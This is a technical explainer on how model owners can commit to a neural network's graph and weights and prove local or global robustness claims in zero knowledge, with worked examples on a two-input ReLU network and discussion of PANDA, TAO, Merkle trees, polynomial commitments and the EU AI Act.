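# Checking robustness claims about a neural network through cryptographic commitments

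## Why outsiders need to check robustness claims, and the tools they use

A machine-learning model is robust if small changes to its input do not cause large or unpredictable changes in its output. Companies and institutions claim that their models are robust, but the people who rely on the models often cannot check this because the owner keeps the internals secret. With cryptography, the owner can publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the model without revealing it, and then prove statements about that model to outsiders without showing them the internals. Researchers can now prove robustness near a chosen input this way, among other properties.

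Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present a proof system of this kind, PANDA, and motivate it with the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict patients' risk levels from their reported symptoms. A clinic considering the model wants to know that a typing error or a synonym in the report will not change the predicted risk. The hospital cannot show this by publishing the model, because the parameters may reveal health information about patients in the training data, which would violate HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Similarly, a regulator may want to know that a trivial difference in stated income does not turn a lender's approval into a refusal, but the lender regards its credit model as a trade secret.

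### Robustness near one input

The models in question are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers x, which may encode an image or a medical record, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation, to each result. If h is the list of numbers coming into a layer, W its table of weights and b its biases, the layer computes

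z = Wh + b, and then σ(z),

where σ is the activation. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Without activations the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum. The last layer usually has no activation and gives one score for each class, such as "low risk" and "high risk", and the network predicts the class with the highest score. From here on "weights" includes the biases.

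An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that somebody picks in order to alter the prediction. Accidental noise can do the same damage, but an adversary searches for the worst case, and a useful guarantee therefore has to cover the worst case too. Local robustness is the property that no such change exists within a stated distance ε, the radius, of a given input x0:

Class(x) = Class(x0) for every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε.

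The symbol ‖x − x0‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single coordinate, so the region is a box around x0 (for two inputs, a square with sides of length 2ε). Certification methods work with scores rather than classes. Write f_c(x) for the score of the class c that the network predicts at x0, and f_t(x) for the score of a rival class t. The margin is the difference

f_c(x) − f_t(x),

and the network is locally robust at x0 if the margin against every rival stays positive throughout the box. Zhong and colleagues also accept a margin of exactly zero, which allows ties; the strict version leaves no doubt about which class wins.

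A network with two inputs is enough to show the definitions at work, and small enough for the reader to check every step by hand:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

g(x) = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

ReLU(z1) is the score for "low risk" and ReLU(z2) is the score for "high risk". At x0 = (1, 0.5), the weighted sums are z1 = 1.5 and z2 = 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, the margin g is 1, and the network predicts low risk. If the second input drops to −0.1 while the first stays at 1, the sums become 0.9 and 1.1, the margin falls to −0.2, and the prediction flips to high risk. The second input moved by 0.6, so this one point is enough to prove that the network is not locally robust at x0 with radius 0.6.

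Evidence for a robustness claim is much harder to get than evidence against it. At (0.8, 0.3), a distance of 0.2 from x0, the margin is 0.6, which is reassuring about that point but leaves every other point in the square of radius 0.2 unchecked. A clinic that can only send queries to the hospital's model may refute a robustness claim by luck or skill, but it can never establish one. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and trying every combination of just two values per coordinate would take 2^784 queries. The clinic needs a certified bound, which is a calculated lower limit on the margin that holds for the whole box, and the usual methods of calculating one start from the model's weights.

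The formula also doesn't necessarily cover every typing error or synonym in the hospital's example. It measures distance between lists of numbers, so whether an altered text falls inside the box depends on how the hospital turns words into numbers. A synonym that a doctor would hardly notice could fall well outside the box.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment scheme works like handing someone a message in a locked box and keeping the key. The receiver cannot read the message, and the sender can no longer change it. To commit to a message m digitally, the sender combines it with a random string r and publishes the result, c = Commit(m, r). The scheme is *binding* if the sender cannot find a different message that fits the same c, and *hiding* if c reveals nothing about m. One simple construction publishes a cryptographic hash (a short digest that nobody can feasibly reverse)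 of m and r together. Without r, anybody who suspected that m was one of a few thousand candidates could hash each of them and compare the results with c.

No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If only one message fits the commitment c, such an opponent can try every message and random string until some pair produces c, so hiding fails. If several messages fit, a sender with unlimited computing power can find a second one, so binding fails. Working schemes therefore base at least one of the two properties on a calculation believed to be infeasible in practice. Owners of large models use more elaborate schemes, Merkle trees and polynomial commitments, so that they can later prove facts about parts of the committed value.

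A commitment alone is no evidence of quality. An owner can commit to a fragile model, or to random numbers, as easily as to a good one. The evidence has to come from a zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret data behind it. Cryptographers call that data the witness. Suppose a woman draws a card from an ordinary deck, keeps it face down, and wants to show that it is red without showing which card it is. She goes through the other 51 cards and lays all 26 black ones on the table. The three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof are all visible in this trick:

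- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. With a red card in her hand, she can always produce the 26 black ones.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier. With a black card in her hand, she finds only 25 others in the deck.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The table full of black cards gives no hint whether she holds the ace of hearts or the two of diamonds.

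The card trick is perfectly sound, but a cryptographic proof leaves a cheating prover a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. Designers can make that chance as small as they like. If a false claim has a one-in-two chance of passing one round of questions, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent rounds. Soundness in the systems relevant here also assumes that the prover has limited computing power, as Zhong and colleagues state in their definition. The zero-knowledge property also has a formal definition. It requires that someone who knows the public statement but not the witness could have written a convincing imitation of the whole exchange. The exchange therefore cannot have taught the verifier anything about the witness.

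In many of these protocols, the prover answers random challenges from the verifier. A standard technique, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, generates the challenges with a hash function instead, so the prover can publish a single file that anyone can check at any time. This is useful for robustness claims because a hospital may have hundreds of customers and does not want to hold a separate session with each.

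PANDA combines the two tools in a commit-and-prove system. The hospital first commits to its weights. The public statement then contains the commitments, the network's architecture, the input x0, the radius ε and the claimed inequality between scores. The witness contains the weights and all the intermediate values of the bound calculation. The hospital proves that it knows values that fit the commitments, and that the calculation on those values yields the claimed bound. Because the commitment is binding, a second proof against it concerns the same weights, so the hospital cannot switch to a more robust model for a later proof and claim that it is the same one.

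### Three ways to let an outsider check

A model owner who wants to convince a sceptical customer that a network is robust can hand over the weights, bring in a trusted intermediary, or make a cryptographic commitment to the weights and prove the claim about them. These options differ in who or what must be trusted.

Handing over the weights requires the least trust from the customer, who can run a certification program on her own computer and check the result herself. But it exposes the owner to several risks. Zhong and colleagues note that the weights are valuable intellectual property, that they can leak information about the training data, and that anyone who has them can mount white-box attacks, which exploit full knowledge of the network. An owner may accept these risks with one customer under a strict contract, but is unlikely to release the weights to the public.

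When an auditor checks the claim, only one outsider sees the weights. The owner has to trust the auditor's discretion, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is awkward when the owner pays for the audit. Secure hardware replaces the auditor with a processor that can run a program in a sealed-off region of memory and sign a statement identifying that program. The owner loads the weights and the certification program into the region, and outsiders check the signature. Outsiders then have to trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and protect the signing keys, and the owner has to trust that nobody will find a way to read the region from outside.

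In the commit-and-prove approach, the customer can check that the proven statement is true without trusting the owner or any intermediary. She relies on the cryptographic assumptions and on the software that checks the proof. She must also make sure that the statement is the one she cares about, which is easy to underrate. Zhong and colleagues warn that owners could present certificates selectively, or that readers could take them to mean more than they do. If the hospital alone picks the inputs, for example, it can publish only the ones that pass. Keeping the weights secret also rules out other kinds of inspection that a robustness certificate cannot replace.

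The main drawback for the owner is computing time. On the larger networks that Zhong and colleagues tested, a calculation that takes less than a second without cryptography takes minutes with it. PANDA also makes the architecture and the size of each layer public, although an owner can disguise the exact dimensions by padding the network with dummy layers and weights. The owner must also rely on the implementation to keep the weights secret. The code that Zhong and colleagues released does not do this yet, because for simplicity they built it from variants of the protocols without the zero-knowledge property. They advise against using it to protect confidential weights.

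None of the three routes assures the clinic that the model answering its queries next month is the one that passed the check. A public commitment at least gives the clinic a fixed reference when it asks whether the model is the same.

### Who asks for the evidence

Zhong and colleagues write that regulators and customers increasingly demand formal robustness guarantees, citing, among other sources, a 2021 paper on the European Union's AI Act. The Act's text supports this only in part. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs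 designed to make the model err.

Article 15 sets no radius, margin or method of measurement. It requires providers to declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but not levels of robustness. Its notion of robustness is also much wider than the formula above. Backup systems and fail-safe plans count towards it, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, in a different paragraph. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identified shortcomings in these provisions and tried to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. A certified bound addresses only one part of what Article 15 covers, so a provider could hold many such bounds and still not meet its other requirements.

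The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The earlier date applies to the lender because Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The later date would apply to the hospital's model if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment.

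Neither Article 15 nor the Omnibus's changes to the timetable require a cryptographic proof. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists more ordinary evidence: a record of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Technical standards might eventually be more specific. The European Commission describes them as voluntary but decisive for legal certainty. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for writing them, and the Omnibus gives this delay as a reason for the new dates. For now, an owner publishes a commit-and-prove certificate by choice or because a customer insists, and Article 15 does not oblige a regulator to give it more weight than a test report.

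## How to commit to a model's graph and weights

Everything a hospital later proves about its model refers back to the commitment, so the hospital can change anything the commitment leaves out without anyone noticing. The commitment needs to cover the graph as well as the weights, because the weights alone do not determine what a network computes.

A commitment to the weights alone doesn't fix the activation function. In the example network, the input (0, 1) gives weighted sums z1 = 1 and z2 = −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the margin is 1 − 0 = 1. If the hospital replaces ReLU with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the margin becomes 1 − (−1) = 2, but the weights stay the same and still match the commitment. Queries may not expose the swap either. Both sums are positive throughout the square of radius 0.2 around x0 = (1, 0.5), so the two networks give identical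 answers there.

The commitment therefore has to cover the computation graph as well: the operations, their order, their connections and their constants.

### From a trained model to a published string

1. Export the model to a fixed list of operators. Software traces the model and writes down each operation with its type, its settings and the operations that feed it. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a system for checking neural-network computations that somebody else runs, do this for models in the programming library PyTorch. Their test models come to between 1,000 and 5,000 operators each.
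2. Put the tensors in a canonical order. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a layer's weight matrix or its list of biases. Alphabetical order by name will do, as long as everybody sorts the same way.
3. Fix the number format. If later proofs need integers, this includes a scale and a rounding rule. With a scale of 100, the weight 0.125 becomes 12.5, which rounds to 13 if halves go away from zero and to 12 if they go to the nearest even number. Two honest people with different rules would commit to different models.
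4. Hash the result, or encode it as polynomials.
5. Add randomness if the weights must stay hidden.
6. Publish the commitment with a date and a version number, in a place where the owner cannot quietly edit it. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, puts the short commitments on a blockchain and keeps the models and data elsewhere.

The owner also has to keep the exact files and the random strings. If she loses either, nobody can open the commitment.

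### Merkle trees

A single hash of the whole file would bind the hospital to its model, but an auditor would need the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the hospital reveal one tensor and prove that it belongs to the committed model.

To build one for the example network, treat the margin as a second layer that subtracts one score from the other. The network then has four tensors, here in alphabetical order:

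t1 = layer1.bias = (0, 0)

t2 = layer1.weight = ((1, 1), (1, −1))

t3 = layer2.bias = (0)

t4 = layer2.weight = (1, −1)

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, let ‖ mean joining strings end to end, and let r1 to r4 be four separate random strings, called salts. The hospital hashes each tensor with its position and its salt, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains:

L1 = H(1 ‖ r1 ‖ t1), L2 = H(2 ‖ r2 ‖ t2), L3 = H(3 ‖ r3 ‖ t3), L4 = H(4 ‖ r4 ‖ t4)

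N12 = H(L1 ‖ L2), N34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)

root = H(N12 ‖ N34)

The hospital publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256 however large the model is. The position numbers, which *OVIG* also includes, tie each tensor to its place in the order.

Suppose an auditor asks to see the weights of layer 1. The hospital hands over t2 and r2, plus the two hashes L1 and N34. The auditor computes L2 from t2 and r2, then N12 from L1 and L2, then the root from N12 and N34, and compares the result with the published root. Altering a single entry of t2 would change L2, N12 and the root. To cheat, the hospital would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. An inclusion proof for one of n tensors needs log2 n neighbouring hashes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes for collections of training documents. Four tensors therefore need two hashes,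 and 1,024 tensors need ten.

The auditor sees t2 in full, so this kind of opening works for a disclosure but not for a clinic that may not see any weights. The hospital could instead prove in zero knowledge that it knows weights with the published hash. Early systems worked this way. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) computes the hash of the hidden weights inside the proof, using Poseidon, a hash function suited to such proofs. But the prover then has to prove the hash calculation over all the weights as well as the neural network's own computation. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) found that with existing methods, checking a hidden model against its commitment could take more than 90% of the prover's time.

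### Polynomial commitments

Many proof systems already turn the calculation they check into statements about polynomials, so it helps to commit to the weights in the same form. Take the weight matrix of layer 1 and number its rows and columns 0 and 1. To build a polynomial W(r, s) that returns the entry in row r and column s, multiply each entry by a factor that equals 1 at the entry's own position and 0 at the other three, and add up the results:

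W(r, s) = 1·(1 − r)(1 − s) + 1·(1 − r)s + 1·r(1 − s) − 1·rs = 1 − 2rs

The formula gives 1 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −1 at (1, 1), matching the matrix's entries. Larger matrices need more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, but the formula is built the same way.

The polynomial also has values outside those four positions, and these make it easy to catch a swap. Suppose the hospital commits to this matrix but calculates with another that has 1 in all four positions. The substitute's polynomial is 1 everywhere, while the committed polynomial is 1 − 30 = −29 at (3, 5). The two agree only where r or s is zero. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws r and s at random from a finite number system with about 2^255 elements, so a random point would miss this swap with a probability of about 2 in 2^255.

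The verifier can make this check without having the polynomial. In the scheme that Zhong and colleagues describe, the owner commits to the polynomial once. When the verifier later names a point, the owner returns the value there with a short proof, called an opening, and the verifier checks both against the commitment. In a proof about the network, the prover reduces a claim about a whole matrix multiplication to a claim about one value of W at a random point. An opening at the last step then shows that this value comes from the committed weights. *VRMaaS* (2026), a scheme for verifying the models that score a language model's answers, checks each opened value against the registered commitment and requires the proof to use that same value. A provider therefore cannot run the calculation on one set of weights and attach the proof to another model's commitment.

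Openings can leak the weights. W(3, 5) is a weighted sum of the four entries, so anyone who sees the values at four suitable points can solve for the whole matrix. In *VRMaaS*, an auditor who checks the openings sees such values. PANDA avoids this by opening masked versions of the matrices. Lycklama and colleagues point out that EZKL, a software tool for such proofs, leaves the random string (here called a blinding value) out of the commitment. The check against the commitment then takes almost no extra work, but the zero-knowledge property is lost.

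Some polynomial commitments also need a trusted setup. In KZG, a common type, somebody computes public parameters from secret numbers and must then delete those numbers. Anyone who kept them could open a commitment to false values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which verifies language models with KZG-style commitments, generated its parameters locally for testing and says that a real deployment needs parameters from an authenticated ceremony. If the hospital generated them alone, customers would have to trust it that the commitment is binding. The method in *Artemis* also works with schemes that need no trusted setup. Lycklama and colleagues used the method to cut the overhead of the commitment checks for VGG, an image-recognition network, from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

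Hashes are fast and need no setup, so they are the better choice for an owner who expects to disclose parts of the model, or to settle disputes before someone who is allowed to see them. Polynomial commitments are usually better for proofs about weights that stay hidden. An owner who publishes both kinds of commitment has to prove that they cover the same weights, because otherwise the model she discloses in a dispute may not be the one she proved robust.

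### Settling disputes within committed tolerances

TAO, by Yao and colleagues, is a detailed example of the hash approach. It is meant for a customer who pays a provider to run a known model and suspects that the provider ran a cheaper one. The model's owner publishes two Merkle roots, one for the weights and one for the graph. The weight tree has one leaf per tensor. The graph tree has one leaf per operator, which covers the operator's name, its type, the function it calls and its arguments. The arguments name the operators that supply the inputs, so the leaves also record the connections. Replacing ReLU with the identity would change the graph root but not the weight root.

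The provider can also commit to interfaces by hashing the tensors that enter and leave any part of the graph during a particular run. Two parties who disagree about the output can compare these hashes to find where their calculations first differ.

They cannot look for the first mismatch between hashes, because honest runs differ too. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because −10^20 + 1 is rounded to −10^20. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so the same model can produce slightly different results from the same input on two machines. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how much each operator's results varied across four types of processor on 50 inputs, and set tolerances at three times the largest differences. These tolerances become part of the commitment, and nobody can change them during a dispute.

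After each run, the provider posts a hash that covers the two roots, the input and the output. A challenger who reruns the model and gets an output outside the tolerance can open a dispute. The provider then splits the graph into consecutive slices and publishes the interface hashes of each. The challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the tolerance, which commits her to accepting the slices before it. The provider splits that slice in turn, and they repeat this until a single operator is left. For the language model BERT-large, this takes about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about 3 rounds with twelve.

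The parties agree on the inputs of the last operator, so they dispute only its output. If the output lies outside a calculated limit on rounding error, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the tighter committed tolerances. The vote relies on most committee members being honest, which Yao and colleagues assume.

They tested the tolerances with attacks that slightly altered intermediate results to change a model's answer while staying within the permitted error. None of the attacks on three models succeeded against the committed tolerances, and 1,000 honest runs per model triggered no disputes. The calculated limit alone let through up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. That limit is already a compromise, since it holds with a probability of at least 99.93% rather than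 always. A strict worst-case limit let through up to 58.6% of the attacks on BERT-large.

When two classes have almost the same score, a difference within the tolerance can decide which class wins. Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance. A bigger obstacle for the hospital is that a challenger has to rerun the model, which requires the weights. TAO therefore suits open models and regulators allowed to see the weights, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, but not a clinic without access to them.

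### A registrar that checks the model first

A commitment binds the owner to a model even if the model is malformed. The dimensions of two layers might not match, or the padding used to bring a table to a convenient size might hold extra weights instead of zeros. Some numbers might also be too large for the proof's arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock and can turn an oversized value into a small one.

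Liang and colleagues assign these checks to a trusted registrar. Before anyone uses the model, its publisher submits the architecture and the weights. The registrar checks the declared structure and the size of the numbers, makes a polynomial commitment to each table of weights, and publishes an identifier for the model. Liang and colleagues apply this to a variant of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It consists of a series of similar blocks, each with six weight matrices and two shorter lists of weights, so each block gets eight commitments. The identifier also covers the dimensions, the rounding rule, the padding rule and the public parameters of the commitment scheme. The registrar recomputes all of this from the exported file and signs only if the result matches the publisher's submission byte for byte.

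Registration is slow, but it happens only once per model version. For HND-32M, the smaller of the two models that Liang and colleagues tested, generating the public parameters took almost 12 minutes and registering one block took about a minute. Registering all 12 blocks of the larger HND-124M took between 10 and 11 minutes.

The registrar is a trusted intermediary, which commitments were supposed to make unnecessary, although customers have to trust it only for the registration. Liang and colleagues convert the model's weights to integers before registering it, and the registrar signs this version without checking that it behaves like the original. In their tests on three inputs, the two versions differed by at most 0.014% after eight blocks. The signature also does not cover the layer that turns words into numbers or the one that picks the next word. The protocol is not designed to keep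 the model confidential, so the hospital could use the registrar's checks but not the rest of the protocol.

### Whether to publish the architecture

PANDA hides the weights and publishes the architecture. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also makes the architecture public. Both parties know which neurons connect to which, and the commitments cover only the weights and the neurons' computed values. When the architecture is public, a customer can read the list of operators and see whether the activation is ReLU.

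Earlier proof schemes require the owner to reveal the network's design. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists what they reveal about convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition: the number and order of the layers, the size of the filters, how far the filters move across the image at each step, and any shortcuts between layers. A lender with a textbook network loses little by revealing this, but a company that spent a year on its design may object.

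An owner who wants to hide the architecture has to commit to it and prove that it is valid, since nobody else can inspect it. Guo and colleagues built a scheme that does both. On the image-recognition network VGG16, proving 64 runs together took 30% longer than with the best earlier scheme, which reveals the architecture.

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, a 2025 Asiacrypt paper by Cong, Chow and colleagues, goes further and shows how to commit to an entire network, including its structure, in a form that stays short even for very large models. The method treats the network as a graph of matrix operations and works backwards from the output, reducing claims about later operations to claims about earlier ones. A record of these steps would reveal the graph, so the prover keeps the record secret and publishes a second proof, which shows only that a valid record exists.

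The README that accompanies *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* reports a test on a network with 1,024 layers and about 1.07 billion parameters. On a server with 64 virtual processors, committing to the parameters took about 21 minutes and committing to the structure took another 12. The commitment is 42 kilobytes long. All 1,024 layers have the same shape, so these figures may not hold for a more varied architecture. A follow-up, *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026), describes the structure with tables whose size depends on the number of matrices rather than their number of entries, and reports faster proofs for deep networks.

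An owner who commits to a hidden architecture still cannot replace ReLU with the identity later. But the customer cannot tell which of the two the owner committed to, and only a proof over the whole graph can show that the calculation followed the committed operations.

### Mistakes that undo a commitment

It is easy to leave out the salts, but without them an auditor can confirm guesses about tensors the owner never opened. In the example network, the auditor who received L1 as part of the proof for t2 could guess that t1 is a pair of zeros and check the guess against L1. Guessing a million trained weights is infeasible, but many owners start from a public model and retrain only a few layers. Anyone can download the public model and hash its tensors, and a match would reveal which public model the hospital started from. Each tensor needs its own salt because the owner reveals the salt when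 she opens the tensor, and a shared salt would then no longer protect the other tensors.

Preprocessing constants are easy to forget because they are often stored in a different program from the network. Suppose the hospital's software subtracts 0.6 from the second input. The network then receives a patient's values of (1, 0.5) as (1, −0.1), and the prediction flips to high risk even though no weight or layer has changed. The constants also determine how large a change to the original input the radius represents. If the software divides pixel values between 0 and 255 by 255, a radius of 0.01 at the network's input corresponds to 2.55 brightness levels in the original image.

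Tensors must be serialized, or converted into a string of bytes, before they are hashed. If the serialization is ambiguous, the owner can decide after committing which tensors the bytes represent. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 could be the matrix ((1, 2), (3, 4)) written row by row or ((1, 3), (2, 4)) written column by column, and a hash of the numbers alone fits both. Yao and colleagues prevent this by hashing each tensor's number type, shape and memory layout along with its bytes. Rounding before hashing also allows different tensors to have the same hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds to eight decimal places so that tiny numerical differences do not change the hash, but the commitment then cannot distinguish values that round to the same number.

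Even a flawless commitment can be made too late. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an owner who knows the audit data before committing can build a model that passes the audit but fails on fresh data.

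## What checking the whole graph proves, and what a robustness bound adds

Once the hospital has committed to its model, it can prove that the model gave a certain answer to a certain input, or that the answer stays the same for every nearby input. Either proof can mislead the clinic if it leaves out part of the model.

### Covering every operation

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines a computation graph as consisting of input nodes, parameter or constant nodes, and operator nodes. A check is *structurally complete* if it covers every operator and parameter of the committed graph and omits, adds or swaps nothing. This is a working term because the literature has no settled name for the property, which cryptographers usually discuss under soundness. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*,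 Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that soundness requires a constraint on every step of an inference, because a dishonest prover can assign any value to an unconstrained step.

A constraint is an equation or a range check that the prover's hidden values have to satisfy. In the example network at x0 = (1, 0.5), the weighted sums are z1 = 1.5 and z2 = 0.5. Let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs. Three constraints are enough to force h2 = ReLU(z2):

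h2 · (h2 − z2) = 0, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2

The equation allows h2 to be either 0 or z2, and the two range checks pick the larger. If a programmer forgets the check h2 ≥ z2, the hospital can set h2 to 0 and prove a margin of 1.5 instead of 1. If all three constraints are missing, it can set h2 to 1.7 and prove a margin of −0.2, which changes the patient's classification from low-risk to high-risk. The clinic's software accepts the proof both times because the hidden values satisfy all the remaining constraints. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have used missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions.

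Counting a proof's constraints does not show whether any are missing. Suppose a proof contains the constraints x + y = 10, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10. Each range check follows from the other two constraints, so a programmer can safely delete either one. If she deletes both, x = −5 and y = 15 become acceptable. Xue and colleagues built a tool that deletes a check only if the remaining constraints imply it. On proofs generated by two widely used programs, EZKL and zkml, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and up to 48.7%, and it cut proving time by a third on average. A structurally complete proof can therefore be much smaller than the one a standard program produces, as long as the remaining constraints allow only the correct result.

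### Two other meanings of "complete"

A proof system is complete if the verifier always accepts an honest proof of a true statement, as in the card trick. Completeness doesn't protect against cheating, because a system whose verifier accepts every file she receives is also complete.

A certification method is complete if it decides every robustness claim given enough time. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) distinguishes completeness from soundness, which means that any property the method reports as satisfied is satisfied. CROWN, the certification method inside PANDA, is sound in exact arithmetic but incomplete. Zhong and colleagues explain that it can verify many robustness claims but not all, and that it cannot reliably show that a claim is false. PANDA is therefore incomplete as a certification method, although it is complete as a proof system.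 If the hospital cannot produce a PANDA certificate for some patient, the clinic cannot conclude from this that the model is fragile for that patient.

### Correct answers and stable answers

Let f be the function that the committed graph and weights determine. A proof of inference establishes

y = f(x) for one given input x.

A robustness proof establishes

f_c(x) − f_t(x) > 0 for every rival class t and every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε.

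*zkComposer* (2026) describes a typical proof of inference as one where the query and response are public, while the weights and some auxiliary values stay private. Such a proof lets the clinic check that the answer it received came from the committed model, but not how the model would have answered a slightly different query. A robustness proof shows which class the committed model predicts at x0, because x0 lies inside the box. However, it only bounds the margin, and it does not show that the model produced any particular answer the clinic received.

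A fragile model can pass even the most thorough check of its inferences. With constraints on all five operations, the hospital can prove that the example network has a margin of 1 at x0. It can also prove the negative margin at (1, −0.1), which showed that the network is fragile. Proofs of inference, like the clinic's queries, can refute a robustness claim but can never establish one.

A bound can also be correct but apply to the wrong graph. Suppose the hospital's network has an extra first layer that keeps x1 and replaces x2 with 3·x2 − 1, and the certification program skips this layer. At x0 the layer changes nothing, since 3 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. For the rest of the graph, the program correctly finds a margin of at least 0.6 throughout the square of radius 0.2. Both sums are positive there, so the margin equals 2·x2, and x2 is at least 0.3. But in the full network, the extra layer turns the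 input (1, 0.3) into (1, −0.1), and the prediction flips.

Leaving out the step that resizes an image can cause a similar problem. In one common form of cubic interpolation, the value halfway between two pixels is 9/16 of each minus 1/16 of each of the next two. If every pixel can change by up to ε, this value can change by up to (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/16 · ε = 1.25ε. Interpolating both horizontally and vertically raises the factor to 1.25², or about 1.56. A certified radius of 0.2 on the resized image therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.128 on the original.

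A calculation that covers the right graph can still be wrong if the certification program has a flaw. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certifiers were unsound in exploitable ways. Some relied on approximations that do not guarantee a valid bound. The paper presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that lets programmers prove their code correct. If the hospital used an unsound certifier, a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the program faithfully would not make the result reliable.

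Robustness also does not make a model useful. A network that gives "low risk" a score of 1 and "high risk" a score of 0 for every patient has a margin of 1 everywhere, so it is robust at every input and radius. If 95% of patients are at low risk, it is also 95% accurate, but it misses every patient who needs urgent care. The hospital could commit to this network, prove all its inferences and certify its robustness at every input. The clinic would need to see its accuracy on high-risk patients to notice the problem.

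Software around the committed graph can keep either guarantee from applying to the final answer. Suppose the hospital sends long reports to the committed model and short ones to a cheaper model. The robustness certificates remain true of the committed model, but they don't cover the answers to short reports. If the clinic demands a proof of inference for a short report, the hospital can't supply one when the two models disagree. Or suppose a filter marks every report containing the word "chest" as high risk. Replacing that word with a synonym can then change the final answer, even if the model behind the filter is robust to the replacement.

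### From one input to all inputs

A certificate at one input does not carry over to nearby inputs. The example network is robust at (1, 0.5) with radius 0.2, so the hospital can certify the square around that point. The square of the same radius around (1, 0.15) overlaps the first, but the hospital cannot certify it because it reaches (1, −0.05), where the sums are 0.95 and 1.05 and the margin is −0.1.

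No useful classifier can be robust at every input. If a network's scores change continuously and it predicts both classes somewhere, there is a boundary between them, and inputs just on either side of it get different answers. Definitions of global robustness therefore need an exception. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions based on the network's confidence, calculated from its scores. With two classes, a margin of g in favour of the predicted class gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), so the example network is about 73% confident at x0.

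- *Asymmetric*: no small change turns a high-confidence prediction into a different one, however unsure the network is of the new prediction.
- *Symmetric*: no small change turns a high-confidence prediction into a different high-confidence prediction.

Suppose a prediction counts as high-confidence above 70%, which means a margin of about 0.85 in favour of either class. In the example network, changing each input by at most d changes the margin by at most 2d. A confident prediction therefore cannot flip within a radius of 0.42, so the network meets the asymmetric definition up to that radius. The margin has to move by about 1.7 to reach a confident prediction of the other class, so the network meets the symmetric definition up to a radius of 0.84. Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric definition because the asymmetric one can fail even for networks that seem secure. The symmetric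 definition makes sense if a doctor at the clinic reviews every low-confidence prediction, but much less sense if the clinic acts on low-confidence predictions too.

Global robustness is harder to verify because it concerns pairs of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between separate inferences. Athavale and colleagues report that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, but the best earlier tool for confidence-based global robustness handled 15 ReLUs. Their tool handles networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50.

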